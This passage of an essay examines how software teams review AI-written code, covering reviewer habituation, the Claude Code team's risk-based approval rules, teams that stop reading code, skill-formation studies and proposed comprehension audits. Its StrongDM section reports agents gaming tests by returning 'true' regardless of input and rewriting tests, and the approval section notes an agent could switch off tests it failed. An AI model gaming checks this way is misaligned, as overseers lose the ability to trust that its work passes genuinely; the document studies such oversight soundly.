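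But the agents may have been getting better, since their makers updated them during those months. A reviewer who approves more and comments less because the code has fewer problems is doing the job properly. Yu and colleagues admit that they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the code improved. They think habituation is more likely, partly because approvals rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date. That's a fair point, but experience also teaches people which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would improve the code too.

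They also rely on the fact that the people whose approvals rose most were those whose comments fell most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have to explain a rejection but not an approval. More approvals would therefore mean fewer comments even if everyone read as carefully as before.

The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes the time before the reviewer opened the page, so it suggests a longer queue but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

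A follow-up weakens the case for habituation a little. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined about 10,000 comments by the same reviewers and found that the comments did not become vaguer or more repetitive over time, contrary to their hypothesis. The comments stayed about 17 or 18 words long, mentioned specific code as often as before, and were as likely to ask for something. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions. We might expect reviewers who were losing interest to write worse comments as well as fewer, but they may instead have written nothing on the changes they skimmed and commented normally on the rest.

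The rise in leniency is compatible with what Agarwal and colleagues found, though the two trends seem opposed. More of the agents' pull requests can get a review while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. The two periods also barely overlap, because the habituation data ends in July 2025, early in the decline in unreviewed merges.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having someone recheck long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed alongside later defects. The drawback of rotation is that the colleague who knows about the label printer is useful because she keeps reviewing the same part of the shop. For critical changes, rechecking a sample of approvals is probably better. If a second engineer carefully rereads 50 approved changes and finds serious problems in five, the company has learned something it couldn't have learned from its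 approval or revert rates.

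## How the Claude Code team decides which changes a person must approve

For each pull request, the Claude Code team uses software to estimate how risky the change is and decide whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Wang (2026) explains the system in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an October account written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt.

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and the amount of code is growing across Anthropic. In the company's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes merged per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Spending one minute on each of 30,000 changes would take people 500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 60 people.

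### Saving reviewers' time without causing more failures

The team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, and without an increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, which seems to mean whoever set Claude to work. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments people write, and how long pull requests wait for a person.

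The condition about reverts and incidents matters because skipping reviews can replace review work with repair work. Suppose the team skips a ten-minute review on each of 100 changes, which saves about 17 hours. If one of those changes causes an outage that takes four engineers a full eight-hour day to repair, the repair takes 32 hours of work, about 15 more than the team saved.

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if pull requests doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, 50 reverts would become 60.

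The revert rate misses some problems, as it did at the company that doubled its output. It also doesn't count a faulty feature if the team switches it off instead of reverting it. The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) suggests in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents. If most of the additional pull requests were small and safe, the reverted share would fall even if the risky ones were no safer than before. The figures therefore can't show that the new system made critical changes safer.

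### Evidence before the pull request

Suppose one engineer on the team asks Claude to correct a misspelled command in the documentation. Another asks it to change the automatic updater, which installs new versions of Claude Code on users' computers, so that it retries failed downloads instead of stopping.

In both cases, Claude must produce some evidence that the change works before it opens a pull request. The team gives Claude something to run, such as tests or a build, and asks it to show the output. For the documentation fix, a screenshot of the corrected page might be enough. For the updater, Claude might cut off a download halfway and show that the program tries again. The team has also built an environment in which Claude can operate Claude Code itself, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, a July interview (Willison, 2026).

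A second agent then reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. This helps because an agent that has spent an hour assuming that a failed download always produces an error message will probably assume the same when it reviews its own code.

Opening the pull request starts the required tests, which run on several operating systems and check that the program builds and packages correctly. Nobody can merge the change if any test fails. The documentation fix will almost certainly pass, but the updater could easily work on one system and fail on another, since Windows, unlike Linux, generally blocks a program from replacing its own file while it is running.

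### Several AI reviewers and a vote

Next, several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents check each suspected bug and vote on whether it is real. The system posts only the bugs that pass this vote, ranked by severity. Claude also does a separate security review. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

In the updater example, one agent might notice that after its last attempt fails, the program installs whatever part of the file has arrived. If the other agents agree, the engineer can't merge the change until Claude adds a check that the file is complete. The vote is meant to remove false alarms, which waste the author's time and lead people to ignore the reviewer.

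This rule is weaker for customers who buy Anthropic's automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a pull request, so a customer's engineer can read a serious warning and still merge the change.

Automated review has raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments from 16% before its introduction to 54% by March 2026, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Claude can write these comments, so the figures are weak evidence of how closely people read the code. They also aren't comparable with the figures from the company that doubled its output, because that company counted only substantive reviews by humans.

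More review comments can also become a problem. InfoQ reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. This could happen if the reviewer objects to some old code near the updater, Claude rewrites it, and the reviewer then examines both the new code and the old code next to it. Almost any large program has enough small faults for this cycle to continue all night.

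*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by a developer who runs a similar system, reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This limit seems sensible, because a change that still has serious problems after three attempts may need a different design. But a fourth round can find real bugs. paddo's own system has no limit, and its repeated reviews of one pull request kept finding more faults in how refunds were handled, though fixes from the previous round may have introduced some of them. When a critical change reaches the limit, a person should therefore review it before it can be merged.

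### Nobody, one person or two

After these checks, a classifier reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. The documentation fix needs no approval. A person must always approve changes to files for billing, the automatic updater and the automated tests, whatever the classifier decides, so the updater change needs approval even if it is only three lines long. Two people must approve the riskiest changes.

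Changes to the updater need a person's approval because the team relies on it to send users fixes. If a new feature crashes, the team can send out a corrected version, but if the updater breaks, users may not be able to receive the correction, and many would have to reinstall the program by hand. The files that control the tests are also sensitive, because an agent that could change them without approval could switch off a test that its code had failed.

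Fixed rules for certain files also protect the team from the classifier's mistakes. If 200 of 10,000 pull requests are critical, and the classifier wrongly marks 1% of those 200 as needing no approval, two critical changes would merge without a person looking at them. A rule that requires approval for every change to the updater prevents this for the updater, but not for a file that nobody realised was important.

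Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, told Willison that the product's system prompt has a code owner, a named person who must approve any change to it. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the AI model receives. Although it is written in plain English, a careless edit could change how the product behaves for every user. Other important areas also have code owners. In July, Cat Wu, also on the team, said that code owners manually review all of the most critical changes to the core of the product, while Claude alone reviews many changes to its "outer layers".

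Complex changes are harder for a code owner to review, so the author sometimes prepares a separate explanation of the pull request. An explanation of the updater change should help if it describes what happens when every download attempt fails. But the reviewer could end up checking the explanation and skimming the code, especially if Claude wrote both.

### Releasing and undoing the change

Approved changes enter a merge queue, which reruns the tests with each change added to the latest version of the codebase. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. For example, one engineer might rename the folder where Claude Code keeps its downloads while the updater change still uses the old name.

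New features usually start behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn them off without releasing a new version. Anthropic's employees get them first, then users on the "latest" channel, and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off the flag, merge a fix or revert the change.

If the documentation fix introduces another spelling mistake, someone can correct the page in minutes. Employees would probably notice if the new updater failed on every computer, but they might miss a fault that appears only on slow connections, because most of them presumably have fast ones. A staged release would then limit how many customers the fault affected, though it wouldn't repair the computers of those who already had the bad version.

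### Who is responsible for Claude's work

According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. If the updater change needs one human approval, it will wait for a person even if ten agents agree that it is safe.

Because the goal allows the author to be the only person involved, the team accepts the invoker, the person who requested the change, as a sufficient human check on many changes. This is reasonable for an ordinary feature, because the invoker knows what they asked for and several agents have already looked for bugs. It would be a poor rule for the updater, because an invoker who forgot about interrupted downloads when writing the request might forget about them again when reading the diff. Having a code owner approve such changes brings in a second person, unless the code owner is also the invoker.

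The team's rule on responsibility is "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. Whoever merges Claude's work is responsible for what the code does afterwards and can't blame the agent. Taken literally, the rule also covers the documentation fix, which nobody had to approve. It gives people a reason to be careful about what they merge but doesn't require them to understand the code, so someone could be responsible for 60 changes merged in a day without having read any of them.

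It is also becoming harder to say who the invoker is. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat service Slack, accounted for 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests by July, Wu told Willison. A user can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request to fix each one, and alert the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. Three months later, the person who gave that instruction might not know that a particular pull request exists, and the engineer who receives the alert never asked for it. A rule that the person who merges a change is responsible for it is at least clear in such cases.

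Even when an engineer starts the work directly, much of it can happen while they are away. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that opens a pull request in the user's name and watches it for up to seven days, while Claude repairs failed tests and responds to reviewers' comments. When the engineer returns, the code may differ a lot from what they last read. The command does not commit changes to files that set rules for agents or for the automated tests, so the user has to commit those by hand.

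### Approvals by Claude at other companies

Anthropic began offering customers a similar system in the last week of November 2026 as part of Claude Ship, a beta product, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. A company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its codebase. If several rules cover a pull request, the strictest one applies.

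The number of people a policy requires can be misleading because the author can count as one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a policy requiring one person may let a change merge when only its author has looked at it. A company that wants an independent review of its updater could require two people, or specifically require someone other than the author. If the policy requires nobody, a pull request written by a bot can merge without any person having seen it.

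Customers can also let Claude approve changes. If a company's GitHub settings require one approval, Claude's can satisfy them. Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the company sets the policy to wait for an automated review first. This is a big change from March, when Anthropic said that its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". An auditor who used to treat GitHub's approval setting as proof that a second person had looked at every change now needs to check whether each approval came from a person.

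### How the team came to trust automated review

The team spent more than six months reducing human review, Wu told Willison. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human review of certain files once it found that Claude was catching 100% of the issues in changes to them. After an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it and adds them to a set of test cases. Later versions of the AI reviewer have to do at least as well on these cases, and the team reruns the cases before switching to a new model.

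This is a much better way to give up human review than letting reviewers fall behind. But a perfect record on a modest number of issues is weaker evidence than it sounds. If people found 50 issues in some set of files, and Claude misses 5% of such issues, it would still find all 50 about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The comparison also leaves out any bugs that both the people and Claude missed, which are the ones that reach users.

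The test on past claude.ai incidents that Anthropic reported in June 2026 has a different limitation, because it covered only bugs that engineers had already missed. Claude would have caught roughly a third of them. This result measures what Claude adds to the existing checks, but not what the company would lose by removing people.

Suppose a codebase has 100 serious bugs, of which human reviewers catch 70. The other 30 cause incidents, and Claude would have caught ten of them. The number of bugs that get through if Claude works alone depends on how many of the first 70 it would also catch:

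| Who reviews the changes | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 30 |
| People and Claude | 20 |
| Claude only, if it catches 65 of the 70 | 25 |
| Claude only, if it catches 50 of the 70 | 40 |

Using both Claude and people is best in every case. The one-third figure is consistent with Claude alone being either better or worse than people alone. To find out which, Anthropic would have to run the reviewer on bugs that people had caught and count how many it missed. The Claude Code team's comparison for individual files is closer to this test.

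Anthropic's reviewer has presumably improved since June, so it might catch more than a third of those bugs today. But if the company used those incidents to improve the reviewer, a higher score on them would be poor evidence that it can catch new kinds of bugs.

### Why experts still review some changes

Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, explained in June where she still wants people involved. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) reports that she always involves her legal colleague when a decision depends on how much risk the company will accept. She also wants specialists to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system must check data or commands from a less trusted source before accepting them. Product managers and designers judge whether a feature works well for users.

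The legal case differs from the others because finding more bugs wouldn't settle it. Suppose the updater could send Anthropic a report whenever an installation fails. Claude can check that the report contains no passwords and explain the privacy rules in each country. But the company will want a person with the proper authority to decide whether slightly faster repairs are worth a small chance of a lawsuit.

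The reason for keeping security specialists is more likely to weaken over time, because a model could learn much of what they know about how attackers behave and which parts of the system are fragile. Fung expects the balance to keep changing as models improve, and Wu says the team is trying to reach a point where humans don't need to be in the loop.

### The objection that every reviewer is Claude

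According to InfoQ, the team says it does not yet have one of the controls it needs. paddo thinks it also lacks another important control, a reviewer from a different AI company. Claude writes most of the code, looks for the bugs and votes on them, so the agents doing this work may all share the same blind spots.

Extra reviewers help much less when they make the same mistakes. If five agents each had an independent 20% chance of missing a bug, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if they miss it because of something they all learned in training, five agents may be no better than one. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

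paddo also checked five weeks of records from September and October. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude, and in 29 of them it found at least one serious bug. One of the bugs let a user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of a second company's model. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also ran at medium effort. More importantly, paddo didn't compare the results with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, adding another model is cheap, and the Linux kernel's review bot already uses several.

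The software company Assembled has combined this idea with approval based on risk. In its system, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex review each pull request separately, and another agent then decides whether to approve it, according to Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks*. The agent can't approve pull requests of 1,000 lines or more, or any that change how the company handles passwords and encryption keys.

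### When nobody understands the whole codebase

Wang and co-authors accept that review should also help the team understand its own code, which automated review does badly if people never read the results. They argue that nobody needs to understand all of Claude Code, because an engineer can ask Claude to explain whichever part they need.

Similarly, Fung says engineers used to look for the person who had written a piece of code, but now they ask Claude first because that person may know little about it. This can work better when the original programmer has left or forgotten why they did something.

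The obvious worry is that the same model writes the code and explains it. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, claudenews (2026) asks how the team would notice when Claude is confidently wrong. Engineers can check many explanations by running the program. If Claude says the updater tries three times before giving up, they can disconnect a computer from the internet and count the attempts. It is harder to check whether Claude has left something out. An engineer who doesn't know that the updater also runs when a laptop wakes from sleep won't think to ask what happens then.

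Partial understanding is probably enough for most changes to Claude Code. It is riskier in an emergency when several parts fail together, because the engineers may not know which parts to ask about. The team's rule that code owners review the core keeps some people familiar with the most important code, provided they read it.

### Where the system may not transfer

Claude Code's developers have some unusual advantages. Their colleagues use the product all day and can report faults before customers see them. Engineers at a payroll software company can't easily find faults this way, because they don't run large payrolls in their own work. Anthropic also makes the model that reviews the code, whereas other companies have to buy it.

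The greatest difference is how much damage a company can undo. If a Claude Code feature breaks, the team can often switch it off, and most users will have lost some time. Some mistakes would be much worse, because Claude Code can edit and delete files on its users' computers. Still, a bank that sends payments to the wrong accounts can't count on getting them back, and reverting the heating controller's update wouldn't repair the burnt flat. Such companies should always require a person's approval for many more changes and spend more on finding faults before release.

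Bugs also do more harm when fixes take longer to reach users. A hospital may install new software only a few times a year, after its own tests, so a fix that takes the developer ten minutes might not reach patients' equipment for weeks. The Claude Code team can usually respond to a bug the same day, so it can accept a somewhat higher chance of letting one through.

Older software may also lack the tests that the system depends on. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users faces a very different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. There, an agent's change can pass every test because nobody wrote one for the part it broke. Even Bronsdon (2026), who no longer reads code and tells others to stop, makes an exception in *My Robot Army* for critical infrastructure and life-threatening systems.

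Anthropic advises customers to be more cautious than its own team is. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* tells companies to require a code owner's approval and have people judge whether the change achieves the plan's goal and whether the risk is acceptable. Some companies can't use the new approval system, including those that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

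A company that can use the system doesn't have to hand over any decisions at first. In observe mode, the system reports what the policy would have decided without enforcing it. A bank could keep its existing rules for six months and look at every serious problem its reviewers found in changes the policy would have let through. If several were in the payments code, the bank would know to keep people reviewing that code.

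## Teams that stop reading the code, and a proposal to test understanding instead

Some teams have gone further than the Claude Code team and no longer expect anyone to read their code, even the most important parts. There is a strong case for this, because when agents write code quickly, reading all of it would take up most of a team's time, and reviewers miss many defects even when they read carefully. The developers who have stopped reading code spend the time on checks that run on every change.

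### A million lines at OpenAI

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers began building an internal product with a rule that nobody would write any of the code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the codebase had about a million lines, including tests and documentation, all written by the company's coding agent, Codex. The team, which grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of colleagues had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

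People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Reading a million lines at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for code, would take 2,000 hours. Three engineers work a combined total of about 2,500 hours in five months, so reading all of it would have left them little time for anything else.

The engineers still decide what to build. They turn users' feedback into conditions a change must meet, and they check whether the result is what they wanted. When Codex gets stuck, they work out what it lacks, such as a tool or a document, and have Codex add it.

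Codex starts a separate copy of the product for each change, operates it through a browser and reads its logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record a video of the fault and another of the repaired version working. Other agents review the code until they have no more objections. Automatic rules control which parts of the code may depend on which others, and the engineers can turn a complaint about one change into a rule for all later ones.

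The main problem Lopopolo describes is gradual decay. Codex copies patterns already in the codebase, so bad ones spread. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Now agents regularly check the code against a list of principles and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but gives no count of defects or outages. The project is good evidence that a small team can build something large and useful without reading most of the code, but without those counts it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. Lopopolo also says that nobody knows how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years.

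The team lets most changes merge with few obstacles, because it can correct mistakes quickly and would lose a lot of time by waiting. That is sensible for a product used mostly by colleagues, but it wouldn't be for a payment system.

### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's servers and databases, so a mistake in its code could let in an intruder. Its AI team nevertheless forbids people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how this works. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

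At StrongDM, people write the specifications, which describe what the software should do. They also shape the scenarios, which describe step by step how a user would get something done. The company also reserves corrections to the system as a whole for people.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents cheated, for example by writing code that returns "true" whatever the input. Such code passes a test that checks only whether a valid password works, but it would accept any other password too. Agents could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code. The team therefore keeps many of its test scenarios outside the codebase and uses an AI model to judge what share of the attempts at them would probably satisfy the user.

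Agents have also built working copies of six services that the software connects to, including Slack and Okta, which many companies use to manage logins. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and cause failures that would be dangerous on the real service. Such testing has an advantage over reading the code, because it is hard to tell from a diff what happens when Okta fails halfway through a login. But a copy may behave differently from the real service in a case that matters.

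An overall satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. If the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and 970 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the score is 97%. But all 30 failures could come from the scenario in which an employee leaves and should lose access, which would mean the software fails to lock out former employees in 60% of attempts. A company that relies on such scores should set a separate, much stricter passing score for its critical scenarios.

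McCarthy doesn't give the size of the code or any record of defects or outages. Willison saw a demonstration, so the system exists, but a demonstration can't prove that the software is secure.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the AI writing the code and the AI judging it may share blind spots, as paddo does about Claude reviewing Claude. The objection is slightly weaker here because people shape the scenarios. The article's point about customers is harder to answer. A customer who asks how StrongDM checked its software would learn that the scores were above a threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. An engineer's approval may also be weak evidence, but auditors know what to ask about it.

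### Martin's case for tests instead of reading

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to make their code easy to read, posted on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints". *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his list, which includes several kinds of tests, measures of code quality and mutation testing.

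Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch errors. A program puts small deliberate errors into the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. In the earlier heating controller example, it might raise the cut-off temperature from 27°C to 28°C. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss a real mistake of that kind, so the agent has to improve them. This is more demanding than measuring how many lines the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking the result.

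Martin compares his agents' code to the machine instructions that a compiler generates from source code. Programmers almost never read those instructions. According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he has learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits". The limits matter because a compiler translates precise text by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what a request in English leaves out. Two attempts at the same request can produce programs that behave differently.

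In *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, Goldsmith (2026) defends Martin with a case in which human review apparently failed. In June 2026, a change with GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix listed as a co-author removed a protection from an automated process in one of the data company Snowflake's public projects. Anyone could then run commands by typing them into the title of a bug report. Five days later, an AI agent from the security company Wiz used the flaw to get a key to some of Snowflake's internal projects. Snowflake fixed the problem that day and found no other intruder.

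Goldsmith argues that a simple program could have blocked the change, because it can detect the removal of such a protection and would block it however reassuring the label. That is convincing for a known type of mistake, but Goldsmith assumes that a person reviewed the change, and Wiz couldn't tell whether the AI tool had introduced the flaw or only failed to catch it. Goldsmith defends not reading code, but still wants a person to read every change to critical files like these in full, and wants payments and deletions to require either a person's approval or a fixed check.

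By 19 August, Martin's own practice had changed. He said he "barely" looked at the code and that controlling the agents was hard work. He had an agent audit each finished task and advised people to read these audits very carefully, especially the parts about what the agent had not done. His agents did small tasks ten to twenty times as fast as he could, but he estimated the overall gain at about five times after including all the checks.

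In October, Seemann noted that Martin had since "walked back on his harness use" (a harness is the set of tools and checks around an agent), but didn't explain what Martin had dropped. According to Arrange Act Assert's account of a later interview, Martin had given up large upfront plans because agents produce beautiful plans that nobody can build. He had gone back to building one or two features at a time and looking at the result. He kept mutation testing and the rules on which parts of the code may depend on others. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about planning, not about whether to read the code.

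### Seemann on knowledge and blame

Seemann first responded to Martin's post by wondering how anyone could know code was correct without reading it. He then decided this was a knee-jerk response, because programmers misread their own code and careful reviews let errors through. He sees engineering as making falsifiable predictions about software and testing them quickly, which people can do without reading the code. An AI process would only have to be better than the human one, and he sees no inherent barrier to this, though he doesn't claim it has happened yet.

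This seems right, but "better" has to mean more than passing tests, since METR's maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed.

Seemann thinks liability is a harder problem to solve. Even if an AI process produced fewer defects than any human one, some would still reach users, and a few would do serious harm. He imagines an engineer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug, and the judge answering that the engineer signed off on the release. In an earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), he gives the example of James Liang, an engineer sentenced to prison over Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

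The Volkswagen example is weaker than it looks because that case was about deliberately deceiving regulators. An engineer who releases a bug without deceiving anyone usually hasn't committed a crime. The more realistic risk is that a court finds the employer negligent because nobody read the code, especially if that code could start a fire.

Seemann expects people to take the risk anyway. He compares them to Tesla drivers in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved the company's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible.

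### When the specification is wrong

Tests can only compare a program with what somebody thought it should do. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) relies on a detailed specification. An agent uses it to write tests in ordinary language before writing the program. The agent then turns the tests into a script, so no AI model has to judge the results. Bouchery concedes that the results are only as reliable as the tests.

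Suppose the specification requires the heating controller to keep using the last temperature reading until a new one arrives. The agent writes a test with a two-hour gap between readings, and the program passes. Mutation testing then changes the program so that it cuts the power after ten minutes without a reading. The test fails, which is taken as a sign that the tests are strong. But that change would have prevented the fire, so stronger tests more reliably preserve the mistake in the specification.

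Better testing can therefore remove only some of the faults. Suppose a product has 60 serious faults where the code departs from the specification and 40 in the specification itself. Tests that catch 95% of the first kind leave 43 faults in total, and tests that catch 99% still leave about 41. At that point, the team would do much better to spend its time on the specification.

This is only partly an argument for reading code, because a colleague could spot the problem with flat batteries more easily from one sentence of the specification than from a diff. But code also contains decisions that the specification never mentions. For example, the specification might not cover what happens after a power cut, when the controller has no reading, and the agent might choose 20°C as a starting value. Someone reading the diff could see the number and ask about it. An agent can list its assumptions,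 as Martin's audits encourage it to do, but it may fail to identify some of them.

Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people can't hand over understanding to AI, and that they need that understanding to take ownership of software. Ewerlöf would let people skip reading the code for prototypes and personal software, but not for most commercial products. This rule seems too strict for an internal tool, but about right for a heating controller.

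### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people understand less when they leave the writing of code to AI. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. Each had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

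Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because code review also depends on finding errors.

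Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
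| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two top scorers let the AI write their code and still understood it well, so writing code by hand may not be essential to understanding it. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway.

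The experiment was also quite different from a team's work with agents. It lasted about an hour, used an old model, and tested how people learn something new, not how well experts keep up with a codebase they know. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because people spend less time thinking about what to ask.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their own program two days later, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which those with access to an assistant did better on a later test without it. Most of that gain went to people who had asked for explanations, so how people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it.

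### Asking people to explain their work

A company's approval records don't show which of its engineers ask good questions. Bodkin and colleagues propose finding out directly through comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work. They designed the audits for the leading AI laboratories, where some researchers now read very little code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

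The auditors work inside the company for months and follow what its teams are doing. They choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment, which may include many pull requests. They pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as a fall in review comments. They prepare without telling the team, then give the team too little notice to learn the code before the meeting.

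The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles an oral exam. The team can use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on the answers. They want to know what the team understood when it accepted the work, not what it has learned since. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team doesn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often can't.

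Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that runs experiments and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team's leader says that the program ignores runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where it does this, but the program actually gives an unfinished run the median score of the completed runs for anything it didn't measure. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one has. The team fails, even though every pull request was reviewed and all the tests passed.

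The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. One critical gap is enough to fail an engineer, but poor judgement is not. In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test that gave a strange result and wrongly concludes that the first result doesn't matter. The engineer passes, with recommendations, because they can explain what they did and what they still don't know.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly can lose permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A team that puts off the meeting for too long faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place.

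Under the proposal, individual engineers are not supposed to face discipline or worse performance reviews for their answers. This would make audits fairer than a system that blames whoever approved a change, because poor answers would delay the release, and managers control the release schedule. Still, an engineer whose answers delay a major launch might reasonably worry that someone will hold it against them.

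### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small sample. Let p be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p, and if the results are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits all pass with probability 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest this as a modest number for three months. Lower failure rates need many more audits:

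| Share that would fail | Audits for a 99% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 459 | 16% |

The auditors need 90 audits at a 5% failure rate, compared with 17 at 25%. Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to complete 22 audits in about three months, so completing 90 in that time would take about eight auditors. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but they are poor at finding one critical component that nobody understands. A company should deliberately choose its most critical components for audit instead of relying on random selection.

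The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and that one result doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors take all 17 contributions from one randomly chosen team, their chance of finding a failure is only 25%. Spreading the audits across teams avoids this problem.

The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of noticing at least one failure.

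### An untested proposal

Bodkin and colleagues say the audits lack real-world testing and the grading rules are underdeveloped. They want a leading laboratory to run a pilot in which failing an audit wouldn't stop any releases. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and they should agree at least 90% of the time if the rules are clear enough.

Agreement between two auditors wouldn't prove that the audits work, because both can be too easily satisfied. If the pilot found no gaps, the engineers might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot couldn't tell which. One check would be to question some engineers about a colleague's work that they had never seen. If they passed, the audit would be too lenient.

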